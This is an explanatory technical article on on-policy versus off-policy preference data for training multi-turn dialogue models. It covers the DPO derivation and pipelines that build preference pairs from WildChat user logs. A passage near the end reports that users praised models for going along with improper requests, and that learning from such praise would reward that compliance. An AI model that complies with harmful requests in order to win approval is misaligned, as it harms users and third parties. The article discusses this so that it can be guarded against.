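# Off-policy and on-policy preference data for training multi-turn dialogue models

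## Preference pairs in dialogue, and who wrote the text

A dialogue model is a language model that answers a user over several turns, using the conversation so far to write each reply. Developers first train it on large amounts of text, then on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and often after that on comparisons between replies, such as preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same conversation, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels may come from a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a model that scores replies.

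The replies in a preference pair can come from the model in training, people, older versions of the model or other models. In reinforcement learning terms, the model in training is the policy, text it samples is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. In a multi-turn conversation, this distinction also applies to the earlier assistant turns in the history that each reply answers. Most preference training methods come from work on single prompts, where the distinction applies only to the replies.

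### From comparisons to a loss

Training on pairs needs a rule that connects "this reply beat that one" with numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from the 1950s. It assumes that every reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

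where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. The model is a simplification: a single score per reply cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

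The older way to use these comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs, and then train the policy by reinforcement learning to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Their starting point is the ordinary RLHF goal, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a frozen starting copy of the policy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

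$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ is the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, the best policy is the reference model with each reply's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible reply, far too many to compute. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

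$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same $x$, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), with the policy itself standing where the reward model used to be. It is easiest to read with a shorthand for the log-ratio of a reply, $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how far the policy's log-probability for that reply has moved from the reference model's:

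$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the reply, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") reply, and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") reply. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with trainable parameters $\theta$, and the logarithms are natural. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

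$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole reply. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so whole replies have large negative log-probabilities. A reply of 40 tokens with log-probability -60 averages -1.5 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% per token.

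$Z(x)$ cancels only if both replies share a history, as they always do in a single-prompt dataset. In a conversation, replies from before and after a user's complaint have different histories, so pairing them requires choosing one history for both.

Consider one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used for DPO. The reference model gives the chosen reply a log-probability of -60 and the rejected reply -50. Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the policy gives the chosen reply -58 and the rejected reply -56. Then

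$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times \big[(-58+60) - (-56+50)\big] = 0.1 \times \big[2 - (-6)\big] = 0.8,$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.371$. Under the Bradley-Terry reading, the policy now implies a 69% chance that a judge would prefer the chosen reply, up from 50%.

The rejected reply is still more likely than the chosen one. It was about 22,000 times as probable ($e^{10}$) and is now about 7 times as probable ($e^{2}$). The loss has still nearly halved, because it depends on how much the log-probability gap between the replies has changed relative to the reference model, not on which reply the policy is more likely to produce. Of the 8 units of change in that gap, 6 came from making the rejected reply less likely. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that the loss can even fall while both replies become less likely.

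Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight shrinks as the policy learns to favor the chosen reply. In the example, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ drops from 0.5 to 0.31, so the same pair now changes the parameters less than it did at the start. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model because a smaller shift is enough to make the loss low. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift of 8 units would give a margin of 4 and a loss of only 0.018, so moving further would reduce the loss very little.

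Computing this takes four log-probabilities per pair and, in Lambert's version, four lines of code. It requires no sampling, and the formula has no term for who wrote the replies. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage of DPO when another model supplies the responses. They also note a weakness, that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much the expected reward rises when the loss falls. A policy can assign a probability to any text, including text it would almost never write, and DPO will train on it.

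### A conversation as a decision process

Researchers usually write a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard description in reinforcement learning of an agent that acts, observes what follows and acts again. In the version of Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, the user's turns are $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and the assistant's replies are $y_1, y_2, \ldots$. The state at turn $h$ is the whole history,

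$$s_h = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, y_{h-1}, x_h),$$

and the action is the entire next reply $y_h$, which the policy samples from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)$. The user then responds with $x_{h+1}$, a draw from some distribution $T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$, and the next state is the old one with $y_h$ and $x_{h+1}$ added at the end. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same scheme but lets the incoming message carry other information besides the user's words, and adds a final state for conversations that are over.

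Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the assistant writes four heated paragraphs. The user asks for a shorter, calmer version, and the assistant cuts it to two calm paragraphs. The user then asks for a line saying that someone will be home on Thursday. The state now consists of three user turns and two drafts, and the action is the complete third email.

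The next state in a dialogue is random because the policy controls its reply but not the user's response. After the same first draft, one user asks for fewer words, another wants a threat of legal action added, and a third copies the text and leaves. Within a single reply, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, so the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, and the only randomness is in choosing that token. Gao and colleagues stress this contrast because methods for single prompts don't have to handle a user's unpredictable responses.

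Randomness also makes it harder to say which of two replies is better. Suppose the assistant had answered the first request by asking how long the boiler had been broken. An annotator who saw only that reply might well prefer a finished draft, but one who saw the rest of the conversation might prefer the question, because the user would need fewer revisions. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues for comparing whole conversations because only the full exchange shows whether the user got what they came for. Labels on single turns are simpler to use, and the DPO loss above is written for labels of that kind.

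The simplest way to apply DPO to dialogue is to treat the history as one long prompt, setting $x = s_h$. Gao and colleagues describe the common practice of doing this for the last turn only. The policy's earlier drafts are then part of its input, but the loss contains no term for their probability, so training on the third draft of an email does not directly teach the policy to write a better first one.

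### Three choices about authorship

Suppose a developer wants to build a preference pair for that third email. The transcript comes from an older model, which wrote the heated first draft and the calmer second one.

The developer can keep the earlier assistant turns, which gives a recorded history, or rerun the conversation with the current policy, which gives a self-generated one. If the current policy usually writes a short, polite email at the first attempt, users will rarely need to ask for a less angry version, and a pair built on the old transcript would train the policy for an uncommon situation. The old transcript would also omit the policy's own frequent errors, such as inventing the date on which the boiler failed.

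The developer can choose the source of the two candidate replies separately from the source of the history. A developer who keeps the old transcript can still ask the current policy for two versions of the email with the Thursday line, and have a person or a reward model choose between them. The replies are then on-policy, although the history is recorded. If the developer instead takes one version from the transcript and another from a larger model, both replies are off-policy.

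The user's turns in a transcript respond to the replies of the assistant that originally took part. In our transcript, "shorter and less angry" responds to four heated paragraphs. If the current policy rewrites that first draft as three polite sentences and the developer leaves the user's turns unchanged, the user objects to anger that is no longer there. Gao and colleagues used this approach in one experiment, taking the sequence of human questions from existing dialogues and letting the policy write all the replies, as if the user had prepared every question in advance. They call the set-up simplified, and its advantage is that the questions come from people. But the resulting history is only half self-generated, because the user turns react to some other model. Getting user turns that answer the current policy requires either a real user or a user simulator, which is a language model playing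 the user.

Crossing the source of the history with the source of the replies gives four combinations.

| | Off-policy replies | On-policy replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded history** | Published pairs from a dialogue dataset such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with transcript and both final replies taken as they stand ("Last-Turn-Offline" in Gao and colleagues) | The same transcripts, with the policy writing two new replies to the last user turn ("Last-Turn-Mixed") |
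| **Self-generated history** | The policy talks with a user, and a person or stronger model then writes the replies at the point the conversation has reached | The policy talks with a simulated user and also writes both candidates ("Last-Turn-Online", and Gao and colleagues' own method, REFUEL) |

The lower left cell is the least familiar in preference training, but it resembles DAgger, a well-known method in imitation learning. In DAgger, the learner acts, and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached.

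A preference pair can mix off-policy and on-policy text. If an editor corrects the policy's third email, the chosen reply is off-policy and the rejected one is on-policy. A dataset can also change category when the model changes, because "on-policy" describes a relation between a text and a particular policy. *WildFeedback* (2024) builds preference pairs from logs of users talking with language models, using the users' remarks between turns as evidence of what they preferred. The conversation histories are recorded data for a model that took no part in them, but for the model that did, they are its own histories, or at least those of an earlier version.

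### Offline is not the same as off-policy

"Offline" and "off-policy" describe different properties of training data, though much of the literature uses them interchangeably. Developers fix offline data before training begins, while online data arrive during training. Text is on-policy if the policy generated it and off-policy if it came from another source. Zhao and colleagues draw much the same distinction.

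Training can be offline or online, and either kind can use on-policy or off-policy data. If a developer samples replies from the starting model, labels them once and then trains on them, the training is offline even though the starting model wrote the text. Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO this way, sampling both replies from the reference model, but they add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. If no suitable starting model is available for such a dataset, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen replies, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data. Online training can also use partly off-policy data by mixing stored replies with fresh ones, which Guo and colleagues describe as technically possible but seldom done.

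Usage varies more than this scheme suggests. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, call DPO off-policy because it trains on a static dataset, so they use the word almost as a synonym for offline. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition of online and offline. It classifies methods by whether feedback arrives in real time, which makes RLHF online and DPO offline. But DPO can run online or offline, so it is clearer to apply the label to a training run than to a loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, make this explicit with a related loss called IPO. Their online version samples replies from the current policy and their offline version reads them from a fixed dataset, but the two are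 otherwise identical.

The disagreement with the largest practical consequences is over whether replies from the starting model count as on-policy. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, count them as on-policy, together with replies from the current policy, and acknowledge in a footnote that traditional reinforcement learning would not. Guo and colleagues consider them off-policy from the second step on, because the policy changes with every update. They distinguish an initial mismatch, between the source of the data and the starting model, from a gradual one that grows as training moves the policy away from that model. Sampling from the starting model removes only the initial mismatch.

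Both kinds of mismatch can be substantial. For the initial kind, Guo and colleagues showed that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, assigned clearly lower log-probabilities to replies from Google's PaLM 2 S than to its own. Length may account for part of the gap, since every extra token lowers the total. The evidence for the gradual kind is better. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied only how often they updated the copy that generates replies to match the copy in training. With no updates, so that all replies came from the starting model, the trained model won 53.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of single-turn instructions, after correction for length. Updating at every step raised this to 83.1%, and updating every 10 steps was only 1.5 points worse, at 81.6%. All three runs are on-policy in Li and Khashabi's looser sense. That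 sense is a reasonable default for preference data, which developers often sample once and then keep, but a 30-point gap is reason enough to ask which version of the model generated the replies.

None of these definitions covers the conversation history. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, both versions draw their prompts from the same fixed dataset, and "online" refers only to the replies. This is harmless for single prompts, which users write anyway, but in dialogue the prompt includes the assistant's own earlier turns. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe training on logged histories as off-policy with respect to the states, and prove a bound under which the resulting error can grow with the square of the number of turns. By their standard, a policy that writes both versions of the landlord email afresh at every training step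 is still learning off-policy if the history always contains the old model's two drafts.

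## Building pairs from logged conversations with real users

Companies that run chatbots collect transcripts in which users react to replies. A user who answers a draft with "shorter and less angry" has unintentionally labeled it as poor. In 2019, before DPO existed, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot on stored conversations with people, using cues such as the sentiment of the user's messages as a reward and penalizing drift from a pretrained language model. In 2023, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues inferred satisfaction from simple signals such as the length of the user's next message. In more recent methods, a language model infers from that message what the user wanted and generates a reply to match.

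Much of the work on building pairs from real users' conversations draws on WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The users agreed to share their chats in return for free access.

### From a complaint to a pair

*WildFeedback* starts from the 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. Applied to the landlord email, its pipeline runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 compares each user turn with 18 short definitions, nine of satisfaction (thanks, praise, taking the advice) and nine of dissatisfaction (asking for a revision, pointing out an error, objecting to the style). It flags "shorter and less angry" as a request for revision.
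2. The developer cuts the transcript just before the reply that drew the complaint, here the four heated paragraphs. The remaining text is the history $x$.
3. GPT-4 summarizes what the user wanted, for instance "the user prefers short, calm emails".
4. A model writes the chosen reply to $x$ with that summary in its instructions. The rejected reply is either the logged one or a fresh one written without the summary.
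5. A judge checks whether the chosen reply fits the summary better than the rejected one, and the developer may drop pairs that fail.

GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Together these make up 12.8% of the total, though conversations containing both are counted twice. To check GPT-4's labels, annotators labeled 50 conversations. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the annotators, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.70 and 0.54.

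Of the turns that GPT-4 flagged as complaints, 83% were complaints, but it flagged only 48% of the complaints that people found. For building pairs, missing a complaint is less harmful than flagging a false one, since a miss loses one training example and a false flag produces a wrong label.

The later the user complains, the more off-policy text the history contains. When the complaint is about the first draft, $x$ contains only the user's opening request, which any policy might receive, but when it is about the third, $x$ also contains two drafts by the old model. Complaints also become more common later in a conversation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify WildChat's user messages and found that 83% of those after the fifth turn were new attempts at the same task that included some feedback.

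### Four ways to fill the pair

When a user complains about a reply, the old model's next reply in the transcript is a candidate for the chosen reply. But old models often failed to fix what the user had complained about. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, scored logged replies from before and after a complaint, using a reward model with both user messages as input. The later reply scored higher 74% of the time in WildChat but only 58% in LMSYS, a log of people comparing chatbots.

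Logged replies can also be poor examples to imitate. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the assistant turns in the WildFeedback conversations, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of those turns came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than Qwen3-4B.

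When a pair includes the logged reply, that reply is usually the rejected one. *DRIFT* (2025) pairs it with a plain sample from the current policy. The other methods below come from *WildFeedback*, which has two versions, and from Jin and colleagues.

| Recipe | Chosen email | Rejected email | Off-policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged reply against a plain sample (*DRIFT*) | The policy's answer to the opening request | The old model's four heated paragraphs | Rejected reply |
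| Logged reply against a stronger model's (*WildFeedback*, GPT-4 version) | GPT-4's email, with instructions to keep it short and calm | The four heated paragraphs | Both replies |
| Reply written with a hint (*WildFeedback*, on-policy version) | The policy's email, with the same instructions | The policy's email without them | Neither by authorship, but the chosen reply answers a different prompt |
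| Samples ranked by a reward model (Jin and colleagues) | The highest-scoring of 64 samples | The lowest-scoring | Neither reply |

All four keep whatever history the log supplies, unless the developer rebuilds it.

A reply written with a hint can be off-policy even though the policy wrote it. The policy writes the chosen email while reading the hint $o$, so the email is a sample from $\pi(\cdot \mid x, o)$, but DPO raises its probability under $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$, without the hint. Suppose the policy gives a short, calm email of 100 tokens a log-probability of -45 with the hint and -70 without it. The difference averages only 0.25 per token, but it makes the whole email about 72 billion times less likely without the hint, so the policy would almost never write it in response to the plain request. If the hint merely confirms what the policy tends to write anyway, the gap is small and the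 reply is effectively on-policy.

The recipes also differ in the evidence behind the label. In the *DRIFT* recipe, the user rejected the old draft, but nobody compared it with the policy's new one, so the recipe assumes that the new draft is better. That assumption is reasonable when the logged model is old. *DRIFT* reports that on AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench (a test built from difficult user requests), training this way on WildFeedback data beat SPIN and iterative DPO, which also train on a policy's own samples.

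### What training on WildFeedback achieved

A model given instructions taken from a user's complaint does not always write a better reply. In a check of 500 pairs, over 70% of GPT-4's chosen replies matched the user's preferences, compared with about 50% for the smaller models, Phi 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. *WildFeedback* therefore keeps all 20,281 GPT-4 pairs but drops the on-policy pairs that fail the check, leaving 9,194 to 11,509 per model. GPT-4 was again the judge, using the summarized preferences as a checklist. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 57% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time.

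Each small model then had one round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies and one round of DPO on the pairs. For comparison, the same models were also trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with new replies from either GPT-4 or the model itself. The numbers are length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, on-policy | UltraFeedback, on-policy | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 |
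|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 40.6 |

Phi 3 and Llama 3 did better with GPT-4's replies, while Qwen 2 did better with its own. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions, Qwen 2 scored 36.1% with on-policy replies and 27.9% with GPT-4's, while Llama 3 scored 22.1% with on-policy replies and 32.9% with GPT-4's. Both versions use recorded histories, so the comparison is about who wrote the replies, but it is confounded because the GPT-4 version has about twice as many pairs and its fine-tuning stage teaches a small model to copy a much stronger one.

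Most of the improvement over the starting models would have come without any user feedback. Models trained on WildFeedback beat the matching UltraFeedback models by 1.3 to 4.3 points in five of the six comparisons and lost by 1.2 in the sixth. The advantage is somewhat clearer on held-out WildChat requests, where Llama 3 trained on the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback beat its UltraFeedback counterpart 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. Its wins rose to 50.8% when the judge had the users' preferences as a checklist, but those preferences came from the same kind of summary as the training data.

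### Rewrites and user profiles

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They classified WildChat's user messages and found that 27.07% open a conversation, 40.40% are new requests, 26.51% are re-attempts with feedback, 4.77% repeat a request without feedback, and 1.25% express praise. Re-attempts with feedback average 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests, but users say in them what to change.

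In one of their two methods, the model uses the user's next message to revise its unsatisfactory reply. The revision becomes the chosen reply and the original becomes the rejected one. The other method covers requests that drew no feedback. The model samples 64 replies, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the chosen and rejected replies.

Both methods also use what the paper calls a persona, which is a list of up to five points about the user's preferences that a language model draws from their past messages. The DPO loss conditions on the persona as well as the history, so the policy learns $\pi(y \mid x, \text{persona})$, and the reward model in the second method also takes the persona as input. In a sample of 5,000 users, 36% preferred concise replies and 50% preferred expansive ones, so a shorter reply is not better for every user.

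The team did not want to train a Llama model on ChatGPT's text, so they kept only the user messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite every assistant turn. This removes ChatGPT's writing from the history, though the user turns still react to what ChatGPT wrote. The table gives scores in percent. In WildChat UserEval, OpenAI's o3 model stands in for the user and judges whether a reply is better than the original ChatGPT reply.

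| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildChat UserEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Replies regenerated without the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Replies revised with the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Samples ranked by a generic reward model | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Samples ranked with the user's profile | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

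The user's feedback added 5.7 points on UserEval and 0.5 on AlpacaEval, and the profile added 3.4 and 0.9. What users said seems to help the model mainly in pleasing similar users. The jump to 77% on AlpacaEval also appears with the generic reward model, so neither complaints nor profiles explain it. The runs with that jump generated new replies during training, whereas the rewrites were a fixed dataset. UserEval also favours the method, since o3 judges against a profile produced with the same prompt as the training profiles. A small human study is reassuring, as its ten participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

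Filtering mattered more than any of these choices. Jin and colleagues drop a revision if the reward model, given the user's profile, scores it below the original. They also drop pairs whose rejected reply is short or scores very badly, and pairs with a large gap between the two scores, which they take as signs of an unclear request. With the filters, the rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based evaluation and 17.7 on the standard ones, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without them. DPO on the pairs also beat supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone.

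### Does the complaint lead to a better reply?

Liu and colleagues took requests from LMSYS conversations in which the user had complained about the reply, and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from scratch and once with the complaint in view. A reward model that saw both the request and the complaint preferred the reply written with the complaint in view 48% of the time, no better than chance. When it saw only the request, it preferred that reply 19% of the time.

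They then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the replies generated from WildChat. Using the informed replies instead of the fresh ones raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn tasks, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, where requests are long and detailed, the same change lowered Vicuna-7B's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral-7B's from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows stated ones less closely. For example, a policy that has learned to keep emails to landlords short and calm may do so even when a tenant asks for four angry paragraphs.

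Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges are at fault. They planted errors in good answers, such as an SQL command that deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones, and asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. Both models also did better with the feedback in real conversations, with Gemini rising from 70% to 89% and Qwen from 26% to 53%.

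Yet when a stronger Gemini model compared Gemini 3 Flash's two answers to the planted errors, it more often chose the one written without feedback. Even when only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for real conversations was 34%, but it is less reliable because the automatic test of whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human judgments on real complaints (kappa 0.24). Agreement on planted errors was good (0.81).

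If this is right, a filter based on a judge's general preferences will throw out good corrections along with bad ones. *WildFeedback* also suggests this, since GPT-4 often preferred the reply written without the user's preferences when it judged without the checklist. A filter is safer if the judge is given what the user asked for, through the checklist in *WildFeedback* or the profile in RLHI. Even then, it may not favor the informed reply, because the reward model of Liu and colleagues had access to the complaint and still showed no preference.

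### Using reactions without pairs

Kleine Buening and colleagues skip the second reply altogether. They take the logged reply $y$ and ask how its probability changes when the model can read the user's next message $o$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy gives to the $i$-th token of the reply, based on the history and the tokens before it, and let $q_i$ be the probability of the same token when $o$ is also in the input. The training signal for that token is

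$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative $A_i$. When a user asks for an email to be made more formal, words such as "Hey" and "Just" score strongly negative, while neutral parts of the email score close to zero. A preference pair, by comparison, marks the whole email as worse. The sum of $A_i$ over a reply is the same log-probability gap that showed how far a reply written with a hint lies from the policy's usual output.

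The method assumes that the policy wrote $y$, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in WildChat. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the training objective. After training on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 14.0% to 15.5% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard. With the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval but fell to 13.4% on the Arena-Hard prompts. The gains are small, but the method required no labels, reward model or second reply.

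Logs can also be used to train a reward model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted 186,000 replies from WildChat into four levels by how satisfied the user sounded, and trained a model to predict the level. They then used it to rank samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from another dataset. Drawing fresh samples throughout training raised Llama's AlpacaEval score from 33.1% to 41.3%, compared with 37.9% using a conventional reward model. Drawing samples once, before training, raised it to only 33.8%. The training pairs in this method don't need logged replies or conversation history, because the logs are used only to train the reward model.

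Conversation turns after the user's next message can also help. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen et al., 2025) used 2,000 logged conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each turn, a language model read the rest of the conversation and listed what the pharmacist went on to find out. The policy then sampled its own questions and was rewarded for asking about something on the list and for stopping when nothing was left. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B more than tripled its rate of precisely targeted questions and ended conversations at the right point over 92% of the time.

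*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activations for each user instead of training the model. It records how the activations differ between the model's first reply and a reply after feedback, averages the difference over a user's conversations, and adds the result to the activations when that user asks something new. The averaging is meant to cancel out follow-ups that only moved the task along. In tests with 40 simulated users, the method raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605.

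### When the label is wrong

The most basic difficulty is telling a complaint from a new request. A user who asks for a line saying that someone will be home on Thursday isn't objecting to the second draft, since no model could have guessed that detail. A pair that marks the draft as rejected would teach the policy nothing useful, or would teach it to invent details the user never gave. The boundary is so vague that estimates from the same log differ widely. Peng and colleagues found negative feedback in 17% of WildChat follow-ups, while Jin and colleagues classed 36% of follow-ups as re-attempts with feedback. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how its social classes see the custom, which looks more like curiosity than criticism.

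Peng and colleagues have the classifier label a message neutral unless the evidence is strong, and then discard most neutral cases. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) separates out constraints that the assistant could have inferred from the user's profile, the context or common sense, which would exclude the Thursday line. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) splits a single message into changes the task required, refinements that apply only under certain conditions, and material that should not change the model. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues already guards against unrelated messages, because they barely change the probability of the earlier reply. For example, when a user follows a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the signal is close to zero for every token.

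A sincere complaint may apply only to the user who made it. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan has given useful information, but not a reason to make every recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% was classified as applying to everyone. They drop feedback that is specific to one user, while Jin and colleagues keep it and attach the user's profile.

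People who comment on replies also differ from those who don't. Satisfied users tend to leave without commenting, so the feedback overrepresents failures, and very active users can dominate the data. Jin and colleagues exclude anyone with more than 100 conversations, since much of that traffic comes from programs. They also found that data from 1,268 users trained a better model than the same amount from 10. But they keep only users with at least three conversations and meaningful feedback, which improves the labels but makes the sample less representative. Filtering also can't add the majority of users, who give no feedback. Ranking sampled replies to requests that received no feedback covers more of what people ask, but the preferences then come from a reward model rather than from users.

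The user may also be wrong. In the human annotations for *WildFeedback*, 18.6% of complaints concerned factual errors, but the classifier's instructions are to judge only by the user's message. A user who wrongly "corrects" a right answer therefore produces the same label as one who catches a mistake, and none of the filters described here checks the facts. Indirect evidence suggests that users are right more often than not. The reward model of Peng and colleagues picked factually correct answers as well as or better than much larger conventional reward models. Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8% by training on complaints about wrong steps in mathematics. However, those complaints came from simulated users who relied on human annotations of the steps, so the experiment reveals little about the effect of mistaken complaints.

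User preferences conflict more sharply with safety, because some users want what a model should refuse. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked models for going along with improper requests. Learning from that praise would reward the model for going along with them. *WildFeedback* adds an instruction that the chosen reply should be safe and uses OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. Jin and colleagues tell the model to follow safety guidelines in its revisions even if the user suggests otherwise.

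Peng and colleagues used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals, and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. On a test where the right choice is to refuse a harmful request, the reward model trained on the uncorrected labels scored the refusal higher only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the one trained on the corrected labels. But on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice, the correction lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%.

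## Building pairs from the replies of other models

A developer without a user log can have language models write the user's turns, the earlier assistant turns and both candidate replies. All of the text is then off-policy. It is cheap to produce, but no user has reacted to it, so developers usually ask a strong model to judge which reply is better. A cheaper option is to take the two replies from models of unequal ability and always mark the more capable model's reply as chosen.

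### Why a weaker model's reply can help

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two replies even if neither is better than what the policy already writes. In that case, fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone would be useless or harmful, but preference training on the pairs would teach the policy to write better replies than the chosen ones.

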